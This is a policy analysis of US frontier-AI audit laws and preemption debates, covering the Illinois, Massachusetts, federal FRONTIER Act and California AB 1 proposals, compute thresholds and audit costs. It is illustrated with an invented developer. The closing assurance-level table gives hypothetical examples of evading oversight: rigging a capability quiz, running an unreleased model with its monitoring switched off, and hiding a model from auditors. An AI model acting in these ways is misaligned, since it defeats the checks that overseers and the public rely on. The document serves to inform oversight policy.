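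The Illinois audit hardly affects any of this, and the act adds no liability for what users do after release. Meta could pass the audit by writing a safety framework that accounts for later changes and following it. Its objection is much stronger against a duty to control a model after release, such as SB 1047's shutdown requirement, though the final version of that requirement applied only to copies the developer controlled.

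Nobody can recall a downloadable model, which is also a reason to check it more carefully before release. Larkfield can add a filter the day after someone finds the gap in its quiz if it offers the model only through its own website, but not if it has published the weights. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that Amodei has made this point about open models. It also notes that companies with closed models stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones. Supporters of open models reply that openness lets thousands of researchers look for faults. However, those researchers can start only after release, and they can't tell from the weights whether the company skipped a test.

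### Could duties meant for giants reach small firms?

NetChoice and Jeremy Kudon's American Innovators Network both argue that compliance costs hurt start-ups most. Kudon told Illinois legislators that an audit was an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers. This misdescribes SB 315, because any company above its $500 million revenue threshold can afford lawyers.

Kudon's concern about the future is more serious. He warned that small companies that adapt large downloadable models might count as frontier developers because the original training used so much computing power. They would then have the lighter reporting duties but would not need an audit. Kudon also expects AI companies to grow so quickly that $500 million will soon be "not that much money". Legislators could raise the threshold as the industry grows, as California's did before they passed SB 53.

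## Should states go further than one another, or wait for Congress?

Nearly everyone in the dispute over audits would prefer a federal law to a set of state laws. OpenAI has argued for one throughout, and Anthropic took the same view when it endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025. The two companies now disagree about a bill in Massachusetts. The state's governor, Maura Healey, called for federal rules in September (NewBostonPost, *Maura Healey Calls For Federal AI Guardrails ‘Before It’s Too Late’*, 2026). *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist* (Moberg, 2026) reports that state senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the bill's AI rules, also thinks regulation should be a federal priority but wants states to step in for now.

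Until Congress acts, Anthropic wants states to keep raising their requirements, while OpenAI wants them to pass matching laws. The companies also disagree about how much state law Congress should override when it does act.

### Floors and ceilings

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law preempts, or overrides, any state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also preempt state law by passing a statute that bars states from regulating a subject at all.

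A federal *floor* sets a minimum that states may exceed. Under the federal minimum wage, for example, employers must generally pay at least $7.25 an hour, and many states require more. A *ceiling* stops states from requiring more than federal law does. Congress set one for medical devices in 1976, when it barred states from imposing safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones.

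Suppose Congress required a yearly compliance audit of Larkfield, the invented developer with the weak virology quiz. If the federal law let states add requirements, Massachusetts could also require an outsider to test Larkfield's model, and the outsider might find dangerous help that the quiz missed. If the law barred states from doing so, Larkfield would face only the compliance audit, which it can pass.

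Congress also has options between these two. It could set a ceiling on state rules for catastrophic risk and leave states free to regulate hiring or protect children. It could wait to displace state laws until federal auditors were at work, or give the ceiling an expiry date. It could also displace state laws without putting any federal duty in their place, which would freeze regulation.

States can also defer to federal law without being preempted. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law that it has judged equivalent to its own, and the Massachusetts bill has a similar clause for incident reports. Under these clauses the state, rather than Congress, decides whether the federal rule is good enough.

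### What the Massachusetts Senate passed

The AI rules in Massachusetts are a small part of an economic development bill that also deals with two-family housing, concert tickets and happy hours. Healey left them out of her original proposal, according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026). A committee version then included a yearly compliance audit. In a letter of 1 July, CCIA and SIIA (2026) asked legislators to study the idea first, as Virginia and Connecticut had decided to do. A week later, the House passed its version 148 to 2, with no rules for frontier models.

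On 16 July the Massachusetts Senate's budget committee proposed AI rules that don't require an audit. The proposal, *Senate No. 3178*, is close to the California law. It would require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model, and tell the attorney general about serious incidents within 15 days. The framework would have to cover everything on California's list, plus the ability of a developer's models to automate AI research.

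OpenAI endorsed a Massachusetts bill on 21 July. Axios reported that it was weaker than a version Anthropic had endorsed some weeks earlier, which required independent testing every six months. Judging by the date, OpenAI's bill was probably the committee's text. Axios also reported that OpenAI's preferred bill didn't let the attorney general sue, but the committee's text does, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

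Two days after OpenAI's endorsement, the Senate passed the bill with an amendment from Senator Michael Rush that restored the compliance audit and added independent evaluations every four months. Ryan reports that no other US state has required such evaluations. Anthropic called the result "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country".

| | Committee text, 16 July | As amended, 23 July |
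|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Required | Required |
| Report on the overall risk from the developer's models | None | At least every 180 days |
| Compliance audit | None | Yearly |
| Independent evaluation of catastrophic risks | None | At least every 120 days |
| Who publishes the outsider's findings | No outsider | The developer publishes the audit; the evaluator publishes the evaluation |
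| Company support | OpenAI, probably | Anthropic |

The amendment, published as the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), would require Larkfield's risk report to include enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion. Larkfield would struggle to meet that standard with its quiz. An evaluator would then assess each type of catastrophic risk separately, with access to Larkfield's most capable models and the right to question the company. The evaluator would also judge whether Larkfield's method was rigorous and its redactions appropriate, and state any disagreement with its conclusions.

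This is an adequacy assessment that includes a model evaluation. It closely resembles the framework Anthropic published in June.

The evaluations could come more often than every four months. Larkfield would have to engage an evaluator within 30 days of each risk report, and could never go more than 120 days without an evaluation. To satisfy both rules, it would need about four evaluations a year if it published a report every six months, but could need only three if it published every four months.

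Some of the drafting needs fixing. For companies that already qualify as large developers, the audits and evaluations would start on 1 January 2027, but the first risk report would not be due until 180 days after the act took effect. An evaluator might therefore start work before there was a report to review. The penalty clause, which Rush's amendment did not change, covers missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and framework violations, but it doesn't clearly cover a developer that never hires an evaluator.

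Finegold argued in the Massachusetts Senate's *Economic Development Bill* (2026), which also announced $75 million to support AI, that the state could have both safety and growth. Safety groups back the AI rules, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Voters also seem to like the general idea. MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* (2026) reports broad support among 1,264 registered voters, though Anthropic paid for the poll and its release was set for three days before the Senate vote.

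A committee of three senators and three representatives has had the bill since 30 July (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). They must agree on one text, and both chambers must pass it by 5 January 2027 or the bill lapses. As of 6 December they had not agreed. Finegold is one of the negotiators, but they could drop the AI rules in a deal over another part of the bill.

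### Why OpenAI and Google object

OpenAI wants Massachusetts to copy Illinois. Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of US state policy, told Ryan that the Illinois audit is like a yearly car inspection, while the Massachusetts evaluations would be like taking the engine apart and putting it back together. He is probably right about the extra work, but the comparison makes the Illinois audit sound stricter than it is. A car inspector tests the brakes against the state's standard, whereas an Illinois auditor will check whether the developer tested its models in the way it had promised.

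OpenAI also warns that frequent reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models, which could protect against some of the attacks that legislators fear. But the amendment doesn't make a release depend on an evaluation, and the state could not use the findings to halt development. Larkfield could launch its model in March and undergo its evaluation in May. The reviews might still cause some delay, because the engineers who answer an evaluator's questions may also be preparing the next model.

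OpenAI may already have paid for much of this work. In November it brought in four organizations to assess its models from the inside, and the amendment lets a developer divide the evaluation among several outsiders with different specialties. If the four organizations met the independence rules and together covered every required subject, their reports might satisfy much of the Massachusetts requirement.

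In July OpenAI's Lehane objected to states in effect making "national security decisions on behalf of the whole country". He has a point, since developers generally sell the same model everywhere and people in Ohio can't vote in Massachusetts. But Massachusetts would require a public report, which people in Ohio could also read. His objection would be much stronger if the state could keep a model off the market.

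OpenAI has changed what it says states should do. On 15 July Lehane listed independent audits among the core elements of a state law. Six days later OpenAI endorsed a bill that, if it was the committee's text, contained no audit. After the Senate passed the stronger version, the company wrote to the negotiators and Finegold on 18 and 19 August to recommend the Illinois approach, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Information. By 9 September Lehane was listing the Massachusetts audits among the measures OpenAI supported. OpenAI had therefore accepted the compliance audit in the Senate's bill but was still resisting the evaluations.

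Google instead objects that nobody has agreed on standards for such tests, so developers can't know what results to expect or whether they have complied, according to Shopifreaks. The amendment partly avoids this problem because the evaluator would give a reasoned opinion instead of a pass or fail. Google's objection is stronger in the first year, because the attorney general would have a year to publish standards for who may act as an evaluator, and evaluations could begin before then.

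Healey is also trying to build up the state's AI industry and keep founders from leaving. The amendment gives start-ups little reason to leave, since the stricter duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue and the definitions do not mention where a company is based.

### How different are the state laws?

Lehane's case for matching state laws depends on differences between them being expensive, but so far the differences are small. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as all centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A single compliance program could cover most of what they require.

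| Duty | How the three laws differ | How Larkfield could satisfy all three |
|---|---|---|
| Working out whether the law applies | Same computing and revenue thresholds | One calculation |
| Safety framework | Similar contents, different starting dates | One published document |
| Report on each new model | Similar contents | One published report |
| Reporting a serious incident | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois | Tell all three within 72 hours |
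| Outside audit | Illinois only | One yearly audit |

Larkfield would still have to send incident reports to three governments and answer questions from each. If it missed a deadline everywhere, the three maximum penalties for a first violation would add up to $3 million, or 0.15 percent of its $2 billion in revenue. It would also need lawyers to watch for small differences in wording. In the Massachusetts House's *House No. 5527*, for example, a catastrophe involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, as in the three existing laws. The Senate changed this to "not less than 50", so a disaster with exactly 50 victims would count only in Massachusetts, but no developer would design its safety program around that difference.

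*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), observes that the strictest state proposals have failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do have become law. This explains why the three laws are similar, and complying with all of them is cheap partly because complying with each is fairly cheap. That should worry anyone who relies on their similarity, because the three laws reveal little about the cost of a stricter law such as the one in Massachusetts.

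The cost of a new requirement is separate from the cost of complying with different rules in each state. The Massachusetts compliance audit copies much of the Illinois wording, including the description of a competent auditor and the reference to "generally accepted auditing standards", so Larkfield could probably hire one firm to do both. The evaluations every four months would be a large new expense, but they would cost about as much if Congress required them. A company that objects to paying for them is therefore objecting to the evaluations themselves, rather than to state-by-state rules.

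A patchwork of state laws would become more expensive if each state accepted only its own auditors, and the New York accreditation bill might lead states to do that. The Massachusetts amendment adds to the risk by directing the attorney general to explore licensing evaluators. States could avoid the problem by recognizing each other's licenses, as they do in some professions. The same Massachusetts bill would have the state join such agreements for psychologists and social workers.

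### What would show that the burden is real?

Companies could settle much of this argument with their own records. Neither Lehane's posts nor the letter from CCIA and SIIA gives a figure for the cost of state differences. California's law will have been in force for a year on 1 January 2027, so developers will soon be able to report how many staff hours they spent complying with it. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect that day, and developers could later report how many more hours those laws required.

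The cost of the patchwork is the difference between what a developer spends to obey several state laws and what it would spend to obey the strictest one alone. Total spending on compliance is a poor measure, because a single federal law would also cost money. If Larkfield spends $4 million on the Illinois audit and $100,000 on extra paperwork for the other states, the patchwork is a nuisance. But Lehane is right if Larkfield has to buy a second audit for $3 million that examines the same records.

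Another form of evidence would be a developer delaying a model, or withholding it from one state, because of a rule that existed only there. Outsiders could easily see this, as they did in 2024 when Apple held back AI features in the European Union and blamed the bloc's competition rules. A direct conflict between state rules would be stronger evidence. For example, if one state required an evaluator to publish a finding and another barred its publication, a developer could not obey both, however much it spent. None of the duties in the table above creates such a conflict.

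Supporters of stricter state laws should also be able to point to a danger that the Massachusetts evaluations found and a compliance audit had missed. If two years of reports contained only what the developers had already published, other states would have good reason not to copy Massachusetts.

### What Congress and the president have tried

The first serious attempt at preemption came in May 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a ten-year freeze on state regulation of AI, with no federal rules in exchange. The Senate removed the freeze by 99 votes to 1.

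President Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws without going through Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list those it considered too burdensome. States with laws on that list risked losing some federal broadband money. The order also asked for a proposal to Congress for a national framework that would preempt state laws, except on subjects such as child safety. An executive order can't repeal state laws, so they remained in force unless a court struck them down. New York's RAISE Act became law eight days later, and Illinois passed its audit requirement the following May.

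In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed audits twice a year in exchange for a three-year preemption of state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Their draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would still have let states regulate how people use the models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

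Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The laws' main requirements would have moved into federal law, and state attorneys general could still have enforced them. California would have lost part of a law on labeling AI-generated content and its requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data.

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the draft turned a floor into a ceiling. He was right that it would have stopped states from going further, and Massachusetts would probably have had to drop its evaluations. But the draft required more than any state did at the time. Illinois had just voted for one audit a year, and the draft's penalties of up to $1 million a day could have exceeded the Illinois maximum for a repeat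 violation on the fourth day.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about the three-year freeze. Legislators would have gained stricter audits nationwide at once, but given up the chance to respond if those audits proved too weak. States have been trying to require audits for less than three years, starting with SB 1047 in 2024. If the freeze had started then, none of the three state laws that Trahan and Obernolte borrowed from would have existed.

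Lehane called the draft "a productive step forward". Some Democrats and advocacy groups told Trahan that it would fail to rein in AI companies, and she responded to that criticism in WBUR's *Rep. Lori Trahan is working across the aisle on AI regulation* (2026). Carson's group ran advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state.

Trahan and Obernolte's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, has a narrower preemption clause. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Caleb Knapp of the group Secure AI Now credited them with having "incorporated extensive feedback". The narrower clause is a concession to states that want to regulate chatbots for children or AI in hiring. It may help Massachusetts much less, because a clause that limits state rules only on catastrophic risk would still cover exactly what the state's evaluators would examine.

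The draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in October also included a preemption clause, but by 30 November Amodei was asking for a law that would mainly set a minimum standard.

Anthropic's position in June was that Congress should displace state rules only on functions it had taken over. That is easier to defend than a complete floor or a complete ceiling. If federal auditors checked every year whether Larkfield had followed its framework, a second compliance audit for Illinois would add little. But the federal audit would be a poor reason to stop Massachusetts from testing Larkfield's model, because the auditors would never have examined the model.

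In September Lehane urged Congress to act before it adjourned. Congress had passed none of these proposals as of early December 2026. Any bill pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, two days before the deadline in Massachusetts.

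## Who would pay for audits, and who would gain?

In Illinois, each developer will pay for its own audit. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bipartisan U.S. House bill from Obernolte and Trahan, would make developers pay for audits nationally and charge them a fee to fund a federal register. A company's view of a mandate may therefore depend on how much the mandate would cost it and its competitors.

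Economists have two explanations for a company that asks the government to impose a cost on its whole industry. The company may want to be careful without losing business to careless rivals, or it may expect the rule to hurt its rivals more than it hurts the company.

### Why a company might want a mandate

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, has one competitor, Brackwell. Each decides whether to have an audit, which costs 1 (the unit could be a few million dollars). A company that has an audit while its rival doesn't also loses 2 in sales, because the rival can release models sooner and cut its prices. An accident at either company would hurt both by frightening customers and provoking harsh laws. Each audit reduces that risk by an amount worth 0.75 to each company.

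| Who has an audit | Larkfield's result | Brackwell's result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only Larkfield | −2.25 | 2.75 |
| Only Brackwell | 2.75 | −2.25 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If only Larkfield has an audit, it pays 1, loses 2 in sales and gains 0.75 in safety, for a net loss of 2.25. Brackwell gains those sales and the safety benefit without paying for an audit. If both have audits, neither takes sales from the other, and each pays 1 for a safety benefit worth 1.5.

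Larkfield does better without an audit whatever Brackwell does. It gets 0 instead of −2.25 if Brackwell has no audit, and 2.75 instead of 0.5 if Brackwell has one. Brackwell reasons the same way, so neither volunteers and both get 0, although each would get 0.5 if both had audits. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A mandate resolves it by removing each company's chance to undercut the other. Amodei's defense of dropping Anthropic's promise to pause has the same structure.

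The result depends on the audit being cheap. Suppose Brackwell has kept poor records, so its audit costs 4. A mandate then leaves Brackwell at −2.5, and it will object. Its objection would be reasonable, because the two companies together would lose 2, whereas they gained 1 when both audits were cheap. In this game, a company is better off with a mandate than with no audits only if its own audit costs less than 1.5.

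A company gains the most from a mandate if it already has an audit and its rival does not. Larkfield would gain 2.75, going from −2.25 to 0.5, while Brackwell would lose 2.25. Only 0.75 of Larkfield's gain comes from greater safety. The other 2 comes from winning back sales, which would happen even if audits did nothing for safety. A company's support for a mandate is therefore weak evidence that audits work if the company has already let auditors in.

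Anthropic was roughly in Larkfield's position this autumn, after it let in METR's staff. It plans to embed evaluators from several organizations, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. OpenAI has since made agreements with four outside assessors, so Anthropic is now less alone in that position.

The game omits the people an accident would injure. If an audit prevented deaths, a mandate could be worth having even if it left Brackwell with a payoff of −2.5. The game also assumes that audits reduce risk. If each audit were worth only 0.25 to each company, perhaps because it checked compliance with a weak safety framework, a mandate would leave both companies with a payoff of −0.5, and both would oppose it.

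The game also leaves out any competitor that the law doesn't cover. If Larkfield and Brackwell each lost 1 in sales to an unaudited foreign developer, the mandate would again leave both at −0.5. This is one reason OpenAI's wish for an international standard makes economic sense.

Customers might also prefer an audited company. If having the only audit raised Larkfield's sales by 2 instead of lowering them by 2, Larkfield would finish at 1.75 and would volunteer for an audit. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, hope for a similar effect. They expect independent verification to become a "trusted signal", as financial audits did, and to give insurers a basis for pricing catastrophic risks. They think the FRONTIER Act would create a market for this work, and say that METR, Apollo Research, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the big accounting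 firms already have much of the expertise. Those organizations would gain customers whether or not the developers benefited.

### Raising rivals' costs

The less flattering explanation comes from Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*. A company that cuts prices to drive out competitors loses money until they leave. If it raises their costs instead, it may profit immediately. Salop and Scheffman note that a mandatory product standard "may exclude rivals while being virtually costless to the predator".

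According to one analysis, an industry-wide wage agreement raised costs for every company but hurt the small ones more, because they relied more on labor than the dominant companies did.

Their model has one dominant company and many small ones that sell at the market price. A new rule makes each extra unit more expensive for the small companies to produce, so they produce less and the price rises. The dominant company profits if the price rises by more than its own average cost. With its output held fixed, the relationship is:

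price rise = (rise in rivals' cost of an extra unit) ÷ [1 + e ÷ ((1 − s) × r)]

Here *s* is the dominant company's market share, *e* measures how sharply customers cut purchases when the price rises, and *r* measures how much more the small companies produce when the price rises. Suppose *s* is 60 percent, *e* is 1 and *r* is 2. A rule that adds $9 to the small companies' cost per unit then raises the price by $4. If the rule adds $1 to the dominant company's average cost, that company still earns $3 more per unit.

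The traditional theory of raising rivals' costs concentrated on variable costs, as Hviid and Olczak observe in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, so it applies less well to audits, which are mostly a fixed cost. An auditor charges Larkfield much the same whether its model answers a billion questions a month or ten billion, so the audit doesn't make the next answer more expensive.

A fixed cost can still help a dominant company if it drives out a competitor or discourages a new one from starting. Suppose an audit costing 4 made Brackwell close, and Larkfield gained 2 in sales. Larkfield would finish with at least 1.75, compared with 0.5 when both companies survive. It would profit from Brackwell's closure without Brackwell having become any more careful.

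A company can also influence a rule by showing that a stricter one is practical. Puller (2006) models companies whose innovations affect the standard a regulator sets. If one company finds a cheaper way to comply, the regulator may demand more of every company, including the innovator, so the innovator has to weigh its own extra costs against those of its rivals. An AI developer that lets in embedded evaluators without losing any secrets makes it easier for legislators to require them at other developers.

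Legislators can limit the damage to small competitors by choosing which companies to cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, rejects the charge that two new California bills would protect the biggest developers, because the bills' meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier labs. That answer works well for a start-up with twenty employees, but it is less convincing for a company just above the threshold for coverage, which may need much the same audit as Google and has far less money to pay for it.

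### Which companies would have to comply?

Every threshold in these measures combines the computing power used to train a model with a test of the developer's size. Illinois uses revenue to measure size, while the ASSURE Act (AB 1), introduced in California on 7 December 2026, uses research spending. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026) says the strongest duties would apply to developers spending more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. The FRONTIER Act requires a developer to pass both tests, over the previous three years.

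| Measure | Computing power | Size of developer | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | Yearly compliance audit |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | More than 10²⁶ | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Yearly compliance audit |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | More than 10²⁶ | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | The audit, plus an adequacy assessment at least every six months |
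| California's AB 1 | More than 10²⁵ | More than $100 million a year in frontier AI research spending | Embedded evaluators assigned by the state |

AB 1 would extend California's AI rules to more companies, according to Washenko (2026) in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*. A second new bill, SB 27, would limit how much of its computing power a developer could devote to AI research. It sets a higher spending threshold of $1 billion a year, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Analyzing SB 27*.

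The next table applies the audit rules to six companies, assuming that each has trained a model above the computing threshold. The figures for Alphabet and Meta come from their published accounts. The others come from company announcements and press reports, and some of these are well out of date for companies growing this fast.

| Company | Public figure | Illinois | FRONTIER Act | AB 1's strongest duties |
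|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | Revenue above $400 billion in 2025 | Yes | Very large | Yes |
| Meta | Revenue of about $200 billion in 2025 | Yes | Very large | Yes |
| OpenAI | Revenue of about $13 billion in 2025 | Yes | Very large | Yes |
| Anthropic | Annualized revenue of $14 billion in February 2026 | Yes | Probably very large | Yes |
| Mistral | Annualized revenue of about $400 million in early 2026 | Not at that level | Large, if it has spent $1 billion in three years | Probably |
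| Safe Superintelligence | No product on sale, and $3 billion raised, by April 2025 | No | No | Yes, if it spends $100 million a year |

The choice of test makes no difference to the four giants. Meta would qualify in Illinois even if it earned nothing from AI, because its advertising revenue counts.

The choice matters for the other two. Safe Superintelligence is a start-up that set out to build a highly capable system before selling anything, and Anthropic's proposed spending test is meant to cover companies like it. Illinois would not cover it, and neither would the FRONTIER Act, which requires revenue as well as spending. AB 1 handles this problem best, but it could also cover a company with a large research budget and no income to pay for an audit.

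The FRONTIER Act's definition of spending includes money spent on security and evaluation, so a developer just below the $10 billion line could cross it by hiring more safety staff. The effect would be tiny at that scale, but the drafters could easily remove it.

### The models below the computing threshold

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic published evidence that the 10²⁶ threshold may be too high. In the essay *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less computing power than the threshold, including some that advanced the frontier.

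The way a law counts computing power could have explained this. Developers first train a model to predict text, then use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. If Kaplan had counted only the first stage, the total might still have exceeded the threshold. But Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

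The FRONTIER Act counts the computing power used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification by the developer. Larkfield could not escape by splitting its work into a run of 6 × 10²⁵ operations and a second stage of 5 × 10²⁵, because the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶. The definition does not mention failed experiments or the computing power needed to run an older model that writes training material for the new one.

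Most of the 2026 Claude models therefore seem to fall outside the bill's definition of a frontier model. Anthropic could still be subject to the law, because a company becomes a frontier developer by training one model above the threshold, and a commenter on the LessWrong post guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, had exceeded it. But the bill requires a safety framework to cover only the developer's frontier models. An auditor checking compliance with that framework might have no reason to look at the smaller ones, even if some of them were more capable than anything a competitor had trained with more computing power.

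The FRONTIER Act would make this hard to fix. A Commerce Department official would review the thresholds at least every two years and take better algorithms into account. Better algorithms let a developer build a dangerous model with less computing power, which is a reason to lower the computing threshold, but the bill would only allow the official to raise it.

Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs since June, and AB 1 uses the same figure. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objects to it. In October he wrote that Anthropic's draft federal bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he added that the threshold was about a hundredth of the level of leading models and could give better-funded labs an edge, EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed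 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports.

Kaplan's statement four days later weakens the comparison, because some leading models evidently used less than a tenth of the computing power Sacks had in mind. Sacks's worry about smaller companies is harder to dismiss. Training with 10²⁵ operations takes roughly 7 million hours on an Nvidia H100, a chip developers have widely used since 2023. At $2 an hour, that costs about $14 million, which many start-ups can afford.

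A start-up at that level would still fall well below AB 1's $100 million spending threshold, so it would not have to admit embedded evaluators. But some of AB 1's other duties apply to every frontier developer. If those duties proved expensive, Sacks would have a stronger case.

The lower threshold could also cost Anthropic more than its rivals. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish said that Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than other developers, so the change might cover more of its models than of theirs. If so, raising rivals' costs would be an unlikely motive for the change. Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's belief because developers usually keep their computing figures secret.

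### What would an audit cost?

There is little evidence on how much a frontier audit would cost. Bauer-Kahan's summary of AB 1 gives no estimate, and neither do Freedman and Hadfield. When the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, it estimated that verification would cost the supplier of a high-risk AI system €3,000 to €7,500. That estimate was for products costing about €170,000, such as software for screening job applicants, so it is little help in predicting the cost of auditing a model that took $100 million to train.

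METR has six people working inside Anthropic. If each cost $500,000 a year in salary and overheads, a team of that size would cost roughly $3 million a year. That would be 0.15 percent of Larkfield's $2 billion revenue, and about 0.6 percent of revenue for a company just above the Illinois threshold.

The same $3 million would be 3 percent of the research budget of a company just above AB 1's spending threshold. The smallest company that counts as large under the FRONTIER Act might have revenue of only $17 million a year, and $3 million would be 18 percent of that. But the company would also be spending more than $300 million a year on AI, so it could afford the expense.

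Delay could cost more than the auditor's fee. Suppose a new model would bring Larkfield an extra $200 million a year. Holding it back for two weeks would cost the company nearly $8 million in revenue. The Illinois audit doesn't delay releases, so this cost would arise only under a law that required a check before release.

The price of audits will also depend on how many organizations can do them. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, report every year on the number of licensed assessors, their capacity and the barriers to becoming one. Those reports might reveal a shortage before it made audits unaffordable.

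### What happened to small companies under Sarbanes-Oxley

An earlier US law shows how a new audit requirement affects companies of different sizes. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron. Section 404 requires managers of public companies to assess their controls over financial reporting, and many of these companies must also have an outside auditor give an opinion on those controls. This resembles the part of the Illinois audit that examines a developer's internal controls.

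The early cost estimates were far too low. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) expected the managers' part of the work to cost an average of $91,000 a year per company. A later SEC survey of companies that also needed the auditor's opinion put the average total at $2.87 million. After regulators simplified the rules in 2007, the average fell to $2.33 million. The later figures include the auditor's fee, but that alone is unlikely to explain a thirtyfold difference. Legislators should be cautious about any early estimate for AI, including the $3 million above.

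Audits also cost small companies more relative to their revenue. The GAO reported in 2006 that the median public company worth $75 million or less paid $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents for companies worth more than $1 billion. Small companies had paid proportionately more before the act too, so section 404 explains only part of the gap.

Peter Iliev's *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010) gives better evidence of causation. Companies with at least $75 million in publicly held shares had to comply years before smaller ones, so Iliev could compare otherwise similar companies above and below that threshold. He found that compliance made reported earnings more conservative, which investors may value, but on balance reduced small firms' market value. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies below the threshold from the section's audit requirement.

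These businesses were much smaller than the ones Illinois will cover. At the rates the GAO found, a company with $500 million in revenue would pay between $650,000 and $5.7 million. The cost would probably be closer to the lower figure if AI audits were priced like financial audits, but AI auditors may charge more than accountants because so few people can do the work. Even $5.7 million would not ruin a company of that size, though it would matter more to one that was losing money.

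Feng Gao, Joanna Shuang Wu and Jerold Zimmerman found in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (2009) that some companies stayed below the $75 million line, and so kept the exemption for small companies, by investing less and paying more cash to shareholders. An AI developer is unlikely to turn away customers to avoid a $3 million audit, but it might find it easier to keep its models below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, since Anthropic has shown that some frontier models need no more than that. If Larkfield kept all of its models below the threshold, it would not need an audit in Illinois, however much revenue it earned.

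## Can outside auditors do the job?

An audit is worth its cost only if the auditor can find problems and is willing to report them. Trade groups such as NetChoice doubt that enough people have the skill, since frontier AI has no agreed audit methods and no certified auditors. Evaluators have now examined several developers closely enough to provide some evidence on this. Auditors may also be reluctant to report problems, because each developer in Illinois will choose and pay its own auditor. The best evidence on whether auditors report what they find comes from factories in India.

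### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues describe in detail what such an audit should involve. They define it as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", together with an evaluation of each developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor would have deep, secure access to non-public information. Their proposal combines a compliance audit with an adequacy assessment, which goes well beyond what Illinois will require.

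They want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can give a false impression of the rest. An auditor might confirm that Larkfield, the invented developer with the weak virology quiz, has good filters on its public chatbot. But its engineers could be using a stronger model with no filters, or someone could loosen the chatbot's filters the day after the auditor leaves. Larkfield might also guard its website well but keep the model's weights on a poorly protected server, where a thief could copy them and then run the model without filters.

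No audit can check everything, so Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to indicate how much confidence readers can place in a result. The Larkfield examples below show what an auditor might find at each level.

| Level | Time and access | Example at Larkfield | Feasible, as judged in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system, with some internal documents and interviews | The model gives practical help that the quiz missed | Yes |
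| 2: moderate | At least several months; partial access to the inner workings of key systems, internal records, wider interviews | Staff ran the quiz five times and filed the lowest score | By early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3: high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine any area | Engineers are using an unreleased model with its monitoring switched off | Not yet |
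| 4: very high | Continuous checks on systems, computing hardware and management | Larkfield has trained a second model and hidden it from the auditor | Not yet |

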